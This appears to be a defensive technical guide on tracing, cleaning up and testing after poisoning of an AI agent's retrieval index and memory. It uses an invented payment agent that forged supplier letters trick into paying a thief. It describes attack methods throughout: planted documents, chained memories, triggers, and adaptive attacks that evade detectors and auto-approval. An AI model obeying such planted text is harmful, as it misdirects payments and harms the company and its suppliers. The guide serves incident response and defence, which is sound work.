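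Cui and Liu tested it with six models, five attacks and two of the question sets from the PoisonedRAG experiments. They scored how closely the marked characters matched the planted ones, with 1 as a perfect match. The averages for the five attacks ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO. Up to 13% of the marked characters on Natural Questions and 23% on MS MARCO were not part of the planted text. Marking individual characters would help most if someone had altered one line of a genuine contract.

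The program has two weaknesses when used on agents. By default, it investigates an answer only if the answer matches text in a retrieved passage, so it may miss cases where an agent obeys a hidden instruction without repeating the instruction's words. It also stops after three rounds of masking, so if five letters make the same false claim, it could miss some of them. There is also little evidence on newer models, because GPT-5-mini gave a traceable false answer in only about 3% to 10% of tests.

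If the agent still takes the bad action when every retrieved passage and memory is masked, the cause may lie elsewhere. Matsuoka points out that a backdoor in the model, a poisoned memory and a malicious plugin can all leave the same record of tool calls, although each requires different forensic evidence.

### Finding the texts that the log does not list

A retrieval log covers only what the agent read in one task. Other poisoned texts may rank just below the ones it read and will move up once those are deleted. Two methods search for these lower-ranked texts using only the question, the wrong answer, and access to the store and its retriever.

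*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics, which retrieves the top five texts for the question and gives each one to a language model along with the question and the wrong answer. The model judges whether the text pushes towards that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. RAGForensics sets the flagged texts aside and retrieves again from the rest until it has found five texts that the model does not flag.

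The researchers tested RAGForensics on three question sets against two versions of PoisonedRAG and an attack that plants instructions. They collected 50 wrong answers for each combination. RAGForensics missed 0% to 3.2% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged 0.4% to 2.7% of the clean ones.

The method was then tested against an attacker with full knowledge of it. In one variation, each poisoned text claimed it would lead to the correct answer, and in the other, the attacker put the correct answer inside the poisoned text. The highest miss rate rose only to 4.7%, and the highest false-alarm rate to 4.3%.

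Those results did not predict how well RAGForensics would work against other attacks. In *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a team that includes everyone who built RAGForensics tested it against nine attacks. Four of them, including AgentPoison, aimed to make the system refuse to answer. Against these four, RAGForensics missed 54% to 87% of the poisoned texts on two question sets. The paper attributes the misses to instructions inside the texts that misled the model judging them. After the team removed everything RAGForensics flagged, the four attacks still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time across five question sets.

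This failure also undermines the original paper's proposed check for innocent errors, in which the team removes the flagged texts and asks the question again. If the wrong answer comes back, the team concludes that there was no attack. With those four attacks, the team would usually have mistaken poisoning for an ordinary model error.

The newer paper's own method, RAGOrigin, depends less on one model's judgment. It ranks the whole store by similarity to the question and divides the ranking into groups of five. It gives the model one group at a time and checks whether the model produces the wrong answer. The search stops when only half of the groups tested so far have produced that answer. If the invented company's first group contained all five false letters and the second group produced the right account number, RAGOrigin would stop after the second group, leaving ten texts to examine.

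It then gives each text u a responsibility score:

RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3

ES is the text's similarity to the question. SC measures how well a second language model can predict the question from the text, and GC measures how well it can predict the wrong answer from the text and the question. RAGOrigin puts the three measures on a common scale and averages them to score each text. A clustering program then divides the texts into two groups by score, and RAGOrigin labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

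In the main tests, which covered five question sets and nine attacks, the tracing method missed less than 1% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean ones. Removing the flagged texts cut the attacks' success rate to 1% or less. Tracing one wrong answer took about two seconds on a server with eight graphics processors.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to defeat RAGOrigin with full knowledge of how it works. They extended the poisoned passages with harmless text, text aimed at a different question, or a string of characters optimised to lower the SC and GC scores. On Natural Questions, the miss rate still rounded to zero and the false alarm rate was at most 4%. The results are strong, but the same people designed both the method and the attacks, and RAGForensics also did well in the paper that introduced it.

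Because its clustering step always produces a higher-scoring group, RAGOrigin will label some texts as poisoned even when the model simply made a mistake. The company should therefore treat those texts as suspects and check where each one came from.

Both methods also start from one wrong answer. If the attacker planted letters about a second supplier, a search based on the first supplier's account number could miss them. To find those letters, investigators need to look up who uploaded the first one and what else came from the same person, account or source. The invented company's ingestion record leads to a supplier's portal account, which uploaded four more false letters in the days after the first. The account has also uploaded genuine documents for years, so the team has to check each document's contents before calling it poisoned.

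### Dating the poisoning

The exposure window is the period during which the agent could retrieve a poisoned item or a copy derived from one. It opens when the first poisoned item enters the index or memory, which may be hours after someone uploaded it. A date printed in the item can't establish when the window opened, because the attacker wrote it.

An ingestion record shows when the letter entered the index. Without one, backups can narrow down the time. If Monday night's backup lacks the letter and Tuesday night's has it, the letter arrived between the two. If a company has 64 nightly backups, and the oldest lacks the letter and the newest has it, restoring the middle one shows which half to search. Repeating this finds the first backup with the letter in about six checks. This method assumes that the letter stayed in the index once it arrived. If an attacker removed it and planted it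 again, the search could identify the wrong night.

The window's opening date is provisional because investigators may still find an older poisoned item. Until they are confident they have found everything, the company can start the window at its last known-good snapshot. That makes the list of actions to review longer, but starting it too late would leave bad payments off the list.

### Derived copies and affected actions

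The effects of a poisoned letter can spread far beyond the letter. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, describes information passing from a document into a prompt, a memory, a tool call, a summary, a workflow rule and finally a file outside the agent. It found little evidence on how to repair what the document has influenced, or on what happens when the agent starts learning again. Because an attacker needs only one working path, a recovery team has to deal with every place where the influence could become active again.

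Searching for the thief's account number finds exact copies. It misses a memory that says only that the supplier's new details are correct, so investigators also need to follow the records of who read and wrote what:

1. List the known poisoned items.
2. Find every task that retrieved any of them.
3. Add every memory, summary, cached answer and record that those tasks wrote.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the longer list until it stops growing.

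This method produces too long a list, because a task can read a false letter without using it. The extra entries are acceptable during an investigation, when the team is deciding what to examine and has not yet deleted anything. The method also catches chains of poisoned memories like those in MemoryDojo.

In the invented case, the search reconstructs these events:

| Working day | Event | Evidence |
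|---|---|---|
| 1 | The portal account uploads the first false letter, which enters the index that afternoon | Ingestion record |
| 2 | The agent reads the letter, changes the bank details and saves the new account number as a memory | Retrieval, tool and memory logs with the same trace ID |
| 3–5 | The portal account uploads four more false letters | Search of all its uploads |
| 6 | The agent reads the first memory, pays an invoice and saves a second memory calling the change "confirmed" | Search for tasks that retrieved the first memory |
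| 15 | The supplier complains and the company suspends the agent | Complaint and suspension records |

The agent made up to 6,000 payments in those 15 days. Of these, 31 are logged as coming from tasks that had retrieved one of the five letters or two memories. Nine went to the thief and 22 to different suppliers. Staff need to compare each of the 22 with its invoice and the supplier's earlier bank details.

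The agent's logs do not cover every bad payment. A separate program pays recurring bills directly from the supplier records, and it sent four payments to the thief after the agent changed the account number. These four bring the review list to 35 payments, and investigators find them only by asking which other systems used the altered record.

Besides payments, the team should list the emails the agent sent, the records it changed and the answers it gave to staff during the same tasks.

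### If nobody logged the retrieved passages

Without retrieval logs, investigators can't use RAGCharacter, but they can still run RAGForensics and RAGOrigin on the preserved store. They may have to guess the agent's original query from the invoice, but the search can still work if the wording is inexact. When Zhang and colleagues reworded questions from the Natural Questions dataset, RAGOrigin still missed at most 2% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean ones.

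The company could then say that its store contains a letter that leads the agent to the thief's account, and that this letter probably caused the change. It could not know exactly what the agent read on the second day, because the index may have changed since. It also could not rule out that the letter had influenced any particular payment.

Every task in the exposure window would therefore count as exposed, and the review list would grow from 35 payments to roughly 6,000. The company can use other records to shorten the list. If a payment matches a genuine invoice and went to an account the supplier had used before the window opened, this theft did not affect it. Memories are harder to clear because, without a record of what the agent had read when it wrote each one, the company has to suspect every memory from those 15 days.

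### Signs of bad scoping

The most common bad sign is probably an incident report that names one poisoned document and mentions no further searches. The first false letter fully explains the changed bank details, so an investigator may stop there, with four letters and two memories still in place. When Zhang and colleagues narrowed RAGOrigin's search to the top five texts, it missed 48% of the texts planted by one version of PoisonedRAG and 80% of those planted by an attack called Phantom. Part of the reason may be that RAGOrigin always splits the texts into two groups, so it has to call some of them clean even when all five are poisoned.

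Another warning sign is an exposure window that starts on the day of the complaint, because that is only when the company noticed the problem. A list of affected payments that includes only those the agent made itself is also a warning sign.

The worst sign is that the index was rebuilt before anyone copied it, because the company can then no longer search it for related documents or show when the first letter arrived. The old index may still be in the nightly backups, so the company should stop its backup system from deleting them on schedule.

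## Cleaning the knowledge store and closing the entry path

The invented company's investigation found five false letters in the index, two memories the agent derived from them, and the thief's account number in the supplier records. The company has already copied the evidence, so it can delete these items, roll the store back to a known-good snapshot, rebuild the index from verified sources, or wipe the store and start again.

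| Remedy | What it removes | Useful content it loses | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete located items | Only what is on the list | Little, unless poison and a true fact share an entry | A derived copy missing from the list survives, or a "deleted" entry is still retrievable |
| Roll back to a snapshot | Everything added or changed since the snapshot | All genuine additions since then | The snapshot already holds poison, or the system kept no earlier version |
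| Rebuild from verified sources | Everything nobody can trace to a verified source | Documents of unknown origin and most saved memories | A reviewer approves a false document, or a connector imports it again |
| Wipe the store | Everything | Everything | Altered records outside the store remain, or a connector refills the store with the same poison |

A connector is the part of the ingestion program that copies files in from one source, such as the supplier portal.

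### Deleting the items on the list

Deletion works well when the team knows exactly what to delete. *MemPoison* (2026) tested this by deleting a known poisoned entry from an agent's memory and letting the agent retrieve again. At three levels of difficulty, more than 90% of the previously poisoned responses were then clean. A team handling a real attack knows only about the entries its search found, so it should expect a lower figure.

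Asking the agent to clean its own memory is much less reliable. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran 310 cases of memory poisoning on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. Where the poison took hold, they gave the agent a general repair request without identifying the poison. On average, the agents removed the poison in 86.3% of these cases, kept every required useful memory in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%.

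The repair's success rate depended heavily on the combination of software. With GPT-5.5 and a memory system called A-MEM, the repair fully succeeded in 93% of cases under one agent framework and 24% under another. Chen, Xie and colleagues ran each case only once per combination, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that wide over more than 260 cases under each framework. The invented company would do better to delete its two memories by their entry numbers than to ask the agent to find them.

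Even then, the entries may remain, because many memory systems mark an entry as revoked instead of erasing it, so that staff can undo a mistake. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five memory systems and found none that enforced revocation in every case. Ordinary searches returned revoked policies, and agents took unsafe actions because of them, even when the prompt explicitly prohibited it. An agent that had read a revoked fact could also write it back to memory.

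In one of the systems, a single retrieval setting determined whether behaviour was safe. A team that checks its deletion with one setting and runs the agent with another could therefore wrongly conclude that the deletion worked. Querying the same store twice is also not an independent check. The researchers' remedy is a guard program between the agent and its memory that withholds entries it can identify as revoked or in conflict with their replacements.

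*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) presents a common format for reading, writing and deleting agent memories, and connects five existing storage systems to it. With one of them, Cognee, deleting an entry by its ID did nothing, because Cognee does not expose the internal IDs that its delete function needs. After any deletion, the company should therefore check the underlying store as well as run the agent's normal searches.

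### Rolling back to an earlier version

A rollback removes even the poisoned items that nobody has found, provided they arrived after the snapshot. The invented company could restore the backup from the night before the first false letter arrived. If the index has gained 9,000 passages since then, the rollback would remove the five poisoned ones and 8,995 others, which staff could review and add back from the preserved copy. But if the thief had also planted a letter a month earlier, the snapshot would contain it.

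Rollback also depends on decisions made before the incident. *MoM* (2026) tested it with honest mistakes instead of attacks. In each of 140 cases, an agent's memory recorded where an object was, a mistaken update changed the location, and a later message withdrew the update. Rollback recovered the right location every time when the system had kept the earlier version, and never when it had not. Another system, Graphiti, kept the original fact in every case but recovered none, because it had no operation for reinstating a fact it had marked invalid.

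Restoring an agent's unfinished tasks along with its memory is dangerous. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that a restored agent may write its requests slightly differently than before, so outside systems treat them as new. The agent could then send a payment twice or restore a revoked permission. The company should restore only the documents and memories, leave the old task queue switched off, and compare any unfinished payment with the bank's records.

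*Selective Revocation and Replay* (Uyar, undated) compares several of these remedies and tests a more precise form of rollback called selective replay. Selective replay withdraws everything derived from a poisoned file, then repeats only the affected memory writes without the poisoned input. If it cannot do this safely, it falls back to an ordinary rollback.

The main comparison used eight chains of tasks and a scripted agent. The table gives the results for attacks that used openly malicious instructions against an agent that retrieves individual memories.

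| Method | Attack still works | Useful memory kept | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | Yes | 0% | 8 |
| Delete the poisoned source | No | 0% | 8 |
| Full reset | No | 0% | 8 |
| Rollback | No | 75% | 17 |
| Selective replay | No | 75% | 9 |

The saving in model calls disappeared when the agent kept its memory as one rolling summary, because selective replay then always fell back to rollback. In Uyar's small test with a real model, Qwen2.5-14B, the attack continued in all six runs without repair and in none of the six with selective replay. In one example, the repair removed a note the agent had saved that sent it to a restricted file, but kept a correct fact about a meal allowance that the agent had also saved.

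These results assume that someone has identified the poisoned source and that the logs record everything derived from it. The test agent also took no outside actions. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a similar method with a useful precaution. The method repeats the affected steps in their original order and withholds each invalid claim until a replacement exists, so later steps cannot rely on it.

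### Rebuilding and wiping

To rebuild its index, the invented company would discard the old one, take contracts and letters from sources it has checked, and create new passages, metadata and embeddings from them. This removes poison that someone inserted directly into the index, which a search of the source documents would miss. However, the company may have thousands of old emails whose origin nobody can confirm, and many of the agent's memories have no source document.

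The same source can also poison the store again after a rebuild. Suppose the company finishes on Friday, but the first false letter is still in the supplier portal. When the connector runs on Sunday night, it imports the letter again. The letter may get a new entry number, so a list of blocked entry numbers would not stop it. Blocking exact copies of the text would not help for long either, because the thief could change one word and upload the letter again.

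Wiping has the same weakness and destroys more useful content than the other options. It still makes sense for a store that is small or easy to replace, such as two weeks of an agent's memories, but far less for a million passages of contracts and correspondence. Neither a wipe nor a rebuild would correct the supplier's bank details.

The company can also use different remedies for different parts of the store. It could delete the five letters from the portal and the index, quarantine the account's other uploads until staff have checked them, and restore the memories to their state on the night before the first letter arrived. Staff would then call the supplier on a number that was on file before the incident and correct the bank details.

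### Recovery-Completeness

It is hard to compare remedies when one removes more poison and another keeps more useful content. Munirathinam combines the two in a score called Recovery-Completeness (RC), which is part of his 2026 benchmark, PurgeBench. The formula is

RC = [2 × ER × UR / (ER + UR)] × RR

ER is eradication, the share of the poison that a procedure removes. UR is utility retention, the share of useful content it keeps. RR is resistance to re-emergence, how well it keeps the poison from returning. Each ranges from 0 to 1. The part in square brackets is the harmonic mean of ER and UR, an average that is low when either is low.

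Suppose a procedure scores 0.90 for eradication, 0.80 for retention and 0.95 for resistance. The harmonic mean of eradication and retention is 1.44 / 1.70, or about 0.85, and multiplying by resistance gives about 0.80. Doing nothing scores zero because eradication is zero. Wiping the store removes all the poison but keeps nothing useful, so it also scores zero. With an arithmetic mean, wiping would score 0.5 before multiplying by resistance, which is far too high for a procedure that leaves the agent with nothing to retrieve.

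PurgeBench plants 30 poisoned entries in a memory store. The five classes of entry are direct, laundered, entangled, dormant and procedural. Munirathinam tried seven recovery procedures on one kind of store. The best procedure, deleting every entry whose recorded source was untrusted, scored 0.64 and eradicated every class except entangled.

The content detectors from Agent Memory Guard, a tool from the security organisation OWASP, scored only 0.036. They look for signs of injected commands and leaked secrets, and tend to miss plausible but malicious facts, which made up most of the planted entries. If a record shows that a letter came from a compromised account, the company has a reason to remove the letter, however normal it looks. Munirathinam concludes that source records and rollback work better than content detection, but reports no separate score for rollback. MoM and Uyar's experiments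 are better evidence for the claim about rollback.

If the five classes were equal in size, deleting by source, the best procedure, removed 24 of the 30 entries, for an eradication score of 0.80. RC would have been 0.89 if no useful content had been lost and no poison had returned. The actual RC of 0.64 suggests that the procedure also deleted useful entries, let some poison return, or both. The invented company would lose useful entries, because the compromised portal account had also uploaded genuine documents.

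In an entangled entry, the malicious instruction is part of an otherwise legitimate memory from a trusted source. For example, a memory might contain a supplier's correct 30-day payment terms, followed by a claim that changes to the supplier's bank details need no confirmation. The source record gives no reason to delete the memory, and deleting it would lose the payment terms. Every automatic method that did not destroy useful content scored zero for eradication on entangled entries.

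Memorywire's recovery tool quarantines suspected cases of this kind for a person to review. Munirathinam suggests that future tools could cut out the malicious words and keep the rest. Cui and Liu's RAGCharacter, which marks the planted characters in a passage, might be a starting point, though they tested it on documents, not memories.

All of this comes from one independent researcher, who designed the memory format, the recovery tool and the benchmark, and who acknowledges that this is a self-evaluation. Each of the 30 entries changes the eradication score by more than three percentage points, so 0.64 is a rough figure. One or two entries could not explain the gap between 0.64 and 0.036, but nobody else appears to have repeated the test.

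### Repairing what the poison produced

Suppose the payment software now refuses transfers to the thief's account. When the agent tries to pay an invoice to that account, the software blocks the transfer and the company's logs record the block as a success. The letter that caused the attempt is still in the index. Even if staff delete it, the agent may try again because its memory still lists the new account as "confirmed".

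Chen and colleagues' survey of self-evolving agents treats blocking the payment, repairing the source and repairing its derived copies as separate outcomes that each need their own evidence. An attack success rate of zero shows that the tested attacks stopped, but not whether their cause is gone. The survey describes a system called SafeEvolve that retires saved procedures after they cause harm. In its tests, agents never retrieved a retired procedure again. This is good evidence that the procedure itself was repaired, but the tests did not track everything derived from it.

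*MemTX* (2026) shows how software could repair derived copies according to their type. When someone withdraws a poisoned record, MemTX finds everything the logs connect to it. It revokes beliefs the agent formed from the record and quarantines summaries, profiles, index entries and shared copies so the system can rebuild them from sources that are still valid. It marks reversible actions for correction and lists the others as irreversible.

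For the payment agent, MemTX could withdraw the two memories and flag the payments to the thief. But for a reversible action, it only logs the correction needed, so someone still has to carry it out. MemTX also gives each tool a fixed label, reversible or irreversible, although a payment that can be cancelled in the morning may be final by the afternoon. Its biggest limitation is that it cannot repair a derived copy if there is no record of where the copy came from.

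A team should therefore claim a complete repair only for the copies it found. Chen and colleagues recommend a deletion report that lists the stores and copies checked, the tests run, the places the team could not reach, and any poison that still appeared or took effect. The invented company might write that it had cleaned the index and the memories but could not check summaries that staff had already emailed to an outside auditor. This is more useful than a general statement that the poison is gone, especially since sampling cannot prove a large store clean.

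### Closing the entry path

The company should close the entry path before it restarts any connector. The thief got in through a supplier's portal account, so the company should first disable that account and find out how the thief gained access to it. The portal should then write to a holding area that the retriever cannot search, because a new password alone would leave every other supplier's account able to put text straight into the index.

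The agent's own write permissions need the same attention. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* attributes memory poisoning to nine structural weaknesses in models, system prompts and the design of agent systems. An organisation that fixes only the component involved in the last attack may leave several of these weaknesses in place.

Review before ingestion lets a person reject a document or memory before the agent can retrieve it. In memorywire, a proposed memory can wait in a queue until a reviewer compares it with what is already stored and approves it, but this approval requirement is off by default. The review screen also has an optional feature that automatically approves familiar patterns after enough consistent decisions. A patient attacker could exploit this feature by submitting harmless entries first.

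The invented company could not afford to have someone read every incoming document, but it could hold any text that contains bank details. It could also require support from more than one source. Chen and colleagues describe a preliminary test of this idea with agents that turn experience into reusable skills. A rule requiring varied sources blocked all 25 malicious candidates that came from a single group of contributors. The rule would also have stopped the five letters, because they all came from one account. It might not stop a thief with two accounts, and according to the survey, coordinated attackers could make their sources look varied.

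Each item also needs a source record that stays with it when the agent summarises or remembers it. The record should include who supplied the item, when it arrived, who approved it and what it may be used for. The permitted use is easy to overlook. A supplier letter may be a good source for a delivery date, but that does not mean it should authorise a change of bank details.

Chen and colleagues report promising results for such labels in one benchmark, AuthMem-Bench. Storing each memory's level of authority and checking it before an action cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero over 350 pairs of tests. The agent's success at authorised tasks stayed at about 40%. The benchmark did not test whether labels help with a later repair, but they would have made the earlier search through the company's logs much easier.

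### Rules derived from the incident

An incident can also show which actions need a new restriction. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, built a system that writes such restrictions automatically. Developers first describe possible incidents in ordinary language, such as copying a sensitive file to an unprotected folder. AIR then works as follows:

1. After the agent uses a relevant tool, the agent checks whether the described incident has happened.
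2. If it has, the agent follows instructions to contain the damage and restore a safe state where possible, then ends the task.
3. The agent writes a guardrail rule based on what happened.
4. In later tasks, the agent checks each new plan against the rule before acting, and AIR blocks any plan that matches.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 agents that wrote code, handled objects in a simulated home, and used a web browser. The percentages below are shares of all the incidents that occurred.

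| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repeat prevented by a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 96% | 94% |
| Simulated home | 143 | 100% | 97% |
| Browser | 47 | 94% | 91% |

AIR raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, although the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 harmless tasks. The checks made harmless tasks take at least 40% longer. When GPT-5 also wrote the initial incident descriptions, detection was 85% for the code agent, 96% in the simulated home and 89% for the browser agent. Some of those descriptions were too narrow, such as one that mentioned a metal fork in a microwave and could have missed other dangerous objects. Others were too vague or required impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend human review.

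The invented company could hold every change of bank details until an employee has confirmed it by calling a number already on file. A rule that blocks the thief's account number would be too narrow, because the next thief will use another account. A rule against acting on any supplier letter would stop much of the agent's normal work.

AIR's results may not apply to poisoned knowledge stores, because its incidents were unsafe actions that followed risky tasks, and its rules block actions without removing any text. AIR also relies on the agent to judge its own plan, so a rule about bank details, like the earlier block on payments, belongs in the software that carries out tool calls.

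### How little of this researchers have tested

Recovery is a small part of the research on agent security. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources and counted 452 separate safeguards, of which 247 were preventive and 141 were for detection. Another 14 (3.1%) were corrective measures, which include memory cleanup and the removal of poisoned documents. Only two (0.4%) were recovery measures, the review's term for measures such as logging, revocation and notifying affected parties.

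The reviewers also found 660 pairs in which a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack. In 382 of these pairs (57.9%), nobody had evaluated the safeguard against that attack. Of the 278 evaluated pairs, the reviewers rated protection as strong in 32, partial in 107 and limited in 139. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

The review probably undercounts repair research somewhat. Truong-Le and colleagues included only sources that reported an attack, and their July 2026 cut-off came before MoM and *Revoked but Still Authoritative*. The two people who classified the safeguards agreed on the type only 69% of the time before settling their differences. But even if they had misclassified a few dozen, there would still be far fewer safeguards for repair and recovery than for prevention.

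## The evidence set and who approves it

The invented company has now deleted the five false letters and the two memories, corrected the supplier's bank details, and put a holding area between the supplier portal and the index. Someone who probably did none of the repairs has to decide whether the payment agent goes back to work. That person bases the decision on an evidence set, which is the records and test results the company has gathered about the incident and the repair.

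A short list of claims is easier to judge than a whole folder of logs, provided each claim comes with a record that supports it and a description of what would disprove it.

| Claim | Supporting record | Finding that would disprove it | Basis in published guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company knows the cause | A trace from the bad action to the poisoned item, with reruns that leave the item out | A bad action that the item cannot explain | Nelson and colleagues; CoSAI |
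| The entry path is closed | The changed settings, and a test item that failed to get through | A new item that reaches the index or memory without review | Nelson and colleagues; Dehghantanha and Homayoun |
| The knowledge store is traceable to verified sources | A source record for every passage and memory, and a check for later changes | An item with no source record, or one that has changed since it arrived | Routine practice in Dehghantanha and Homayoun; inferred as a condition for return |
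| The agent resists the original attack and variants of it | Replays on the old and cleaned stores, and results for new attacks | An attack that still works | CoSAI |
| The agent still does its ordinary work | Results on a fixed set of ordinary tasks | Tasks the agent used to complete and now fails | Megas and colleagues, in draft |
| Monitoring and a tested way to suspend the agent are in place | Alerts that fired in a test, and a timed suspension drill | A silent alert, or a tool that kept working after the switch-off | Nelson and colleagues and CoSAI for monitoring; inferred for the drill |

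None of these documents contains the list itself, and two of its requirements go beyond them. The first is traceability. As everyday protection, Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend computing a hash of each document at ingestion (a short code that changes if anyone alters the text) and keeping a log that exposes tampering. The case for also requiring this before an agent returns to service is that nobody can read a million passages, so knowing where each one came from is the next best thing. But a valid signature does not make a document true. The thief's letters arrived through a genuine supplier account, and their hashes would have matched. A document can therefore count as verified only if someone has checked its source as well as the file.

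The second is the suspension drill. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise practising the emergency stop periodically to check how fast it works and whether the logs record it. It makes sense to run the drill just before the agent returns to service, because the agent has already failed once and nobody can prove the repair is complete, so it may well need to be stopped again.

### Replaying the incident

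In a replay, testers give the agent the same supplier invoice twice, once with the preserved copy of the poisoned store and once with the cleaned store. They use simulated payment tools in both runs. They also keep the model, prompt and settings the same and leave any new safeguards off, so that only the store differs.

| Old store | Cleaned store | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Agent changes the account | Agent leaves it alone | The cleaning removed the cause of this failure |
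| Agent changes the account | Agent changes the account | Poison remains, or the cause lies outside the store |
| Agent leaves it alone | Agent leaves it alone | The testers have not reproduced the incident, so the clean result proves nothing |
| Agent leaves it alone | Agent changes the account | Deletion may have moved another poisoned item up the ranking |

Testers may be unable to reproduce the incident if the model has changed since. *The AI Incident Runbook* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that a company that calls a vendor's model by a general name instead of a fixed version may never learn which version was running. Outputs also vary from run to run, so testers need several runs on each store.

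Another replay uses the old store with the new safeguards switched on. Testers should record what the agent proposed and what the software allowed. If the agent proposes the thief's account number and the software holds the change, the safeguard works, but the agent is as easy to fool as before.

### Why a clean replay proves little

Replaying a request after the poisoned documents are removed tests whether the cleanup worked for that request. It hardly tests the agent, which no longer has any poisoned text to resist. The agent's resistance still matters because the next attacker will write a different document.

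NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how much difference new attacks can make and reported the results in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post first published in January 2025. The agent ran on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an agent encounters hostile text while doing a legitimate task. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time.

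CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then asked red teamers to write attacks specifically for this model. The red teamers developed the attacks on some tasks in one simulated workplace and tested them on other tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the three other simulated workplaces, though they weren't designed for them. The model dates from October 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents, but a team that had tested only the known attacks would have badly overestimated its system's resistance to attack.

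A single clean run is weak evidence even about the letter the testers used, because a thief who can upload a letter every day gets more than one attempt. When CAISI tested attacks on five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 attempts.

Later models are harder to fool but not immune. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* describes a three-week competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models more than 272,000 times. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and hid it from the user, so these figures leave out attacks that a user would have noticed.

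Participants kept breaking the models at a roughly constant rate until the end. A report that testers found no working attack therefore means little unless it also states how many testers there were and how long they tried, since an afternoon of testing by two engineers is weak evidence.

### Variants, planted items and ordinary tasks

People who did not build the fix should write the variants. They should know how it works, since a determined attacker may find out, and they should change more than the wording. For the payment agent, they might:

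- name a different supplier
- send the letter by email instead of through the portal
- split the false claim between two documents
- replace the false fact with an instruction to the agent
- plant a memory that takes effect only when an invoice contains a certain phrase

Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend turning each incident into a permanent test and rotating hidden variants of it, so that developers don't tune the system to tests they know. Once the repair team has seen a variant the system failed and patched the system, passing that variant shows only that the patch works, so the next round needs new variants.

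Testers can plant poisoned items in a test copy of the store to learn things that a replay can't show. Items they upload through the portal show whether the holding area stops them. Items they place directly in the index show what the agent does if the holding area fails. Testers can also use planted items to check the investigators' own search. Suppose they hide 20 false letters and the search team, which doesn't know where they are, finds 16. The original search could then have missed real poisoned letters of the same kind. If the team finds all 20, that is encouraging, but only for letters resembling the ones the testers thought to plant.

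AWS recommends a similar exercise for agents in general, in which teams deliberately cause failures outside the live system to test whether recovery works. The test copy needs to be well isolated, because a planted letter that leaks into the live index becomes a real poisoned item. As a precaution, the false account number could belong to the company running the test.

The last test is a regression set, a fixed collection of ordinary tasks with answers that staff have checked. It should include genuine changes of bank details, since a fix that blocked all of them would pass every attack test but leave the agent unable to do that job. It should also include questions that depend on documents the company has deleted or quarantined. As AgentPoison showed, a high score is evidence only that the agent handles ordinary work correctly.

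IAPP's *AI incident response plans*, an undated article from an association of privacy professionals, recommends both sorts of evidence: documented tests aimed at the harm that occurred, and performance benchmarks before a system returns to production. It also advises checking upstream and downstream systems. In the invented company, the customer-service agent searches the same index, so it needs its own replay.

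Results should be reported separately for each harmful action. CAISI found that its 57% average hid large differences between tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files. An average over the payment agent's tools could look good even if the tool that changes bank details fails often. The number of tests needed and the number of failures allowed depend on how much harm each action could do.

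### Who decides

CoSAI's framework includes an example table of responsibilities for declaring an incident, investigating it, taking the model offline, communicating with outsiders and writing the post-mortem. For taking the model offline, the incident commander has final authority, an AI engineer does the work, legal staff advise and communications staff are kept informed. The table has no row for returning the model to service and no column for the business owner, the manager whose department uses the system.

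CoSAI tells organisations to adapt the table, so a company can add what is missing. IAPP's article has the same gap, as it asks who can make the "no-go" decision to stop a system but not who can restart it.

Giving the incident commander the new row as well would probably be a mistake. Stopping the agent has to be fast, but returning it to service can wait a day for someone else's judgment. An incident commander also naturally wants to close the incident.

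The repair team should not approve the return alone either. The main problem is shared blind spots, more than dishonesty. If the engineers assumed that all poison arrives through the portal, their fix will guard only the portal and their tests will check only the portal. RAGForensics held up against its developers' own attacks but failed against four others in a later paper. CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% also came from bringing in people to write new attacks. Both examples show how much a result depends on who designs the test, though neither is a study of approval decisions.

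CoSAI calls for separation of duties between the companies that provide AI and those that use it. Applying the same principle inside one organisation is an inference from ordinary financial control, where the clerk who enters a payment does not also approve it.

In the invented company, the finance director could make the decision with advice from three people. The security lead judges whether the evidence supports the claims about the cause, the entry path, the store, the attacks and the suspension drill. The accounts-payable manager, as business owner, judges whether the agent does its ordinary work well enough and what another failure would cost. Legal staff judge whether the company has preserved the evidence, made the required reports and told the suppliers it has to tell. CoSAI lists several laws with their own reporting rules, including the EU's GDPR for personal data and DORA for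 financial firms.

The finance director should not be able to overrule the security lead on whether a claim is proven, but may accept the risk of an unproven claim in writing and under their own name. This separates judging the evidence from accepting the risk, and it prevents the security lead, who is little affected by a long suspension, from blocking the agent's return indefinitely. A firm too small to have all these people could at least ask someone outside the repair team to write the variants and sign off the results.

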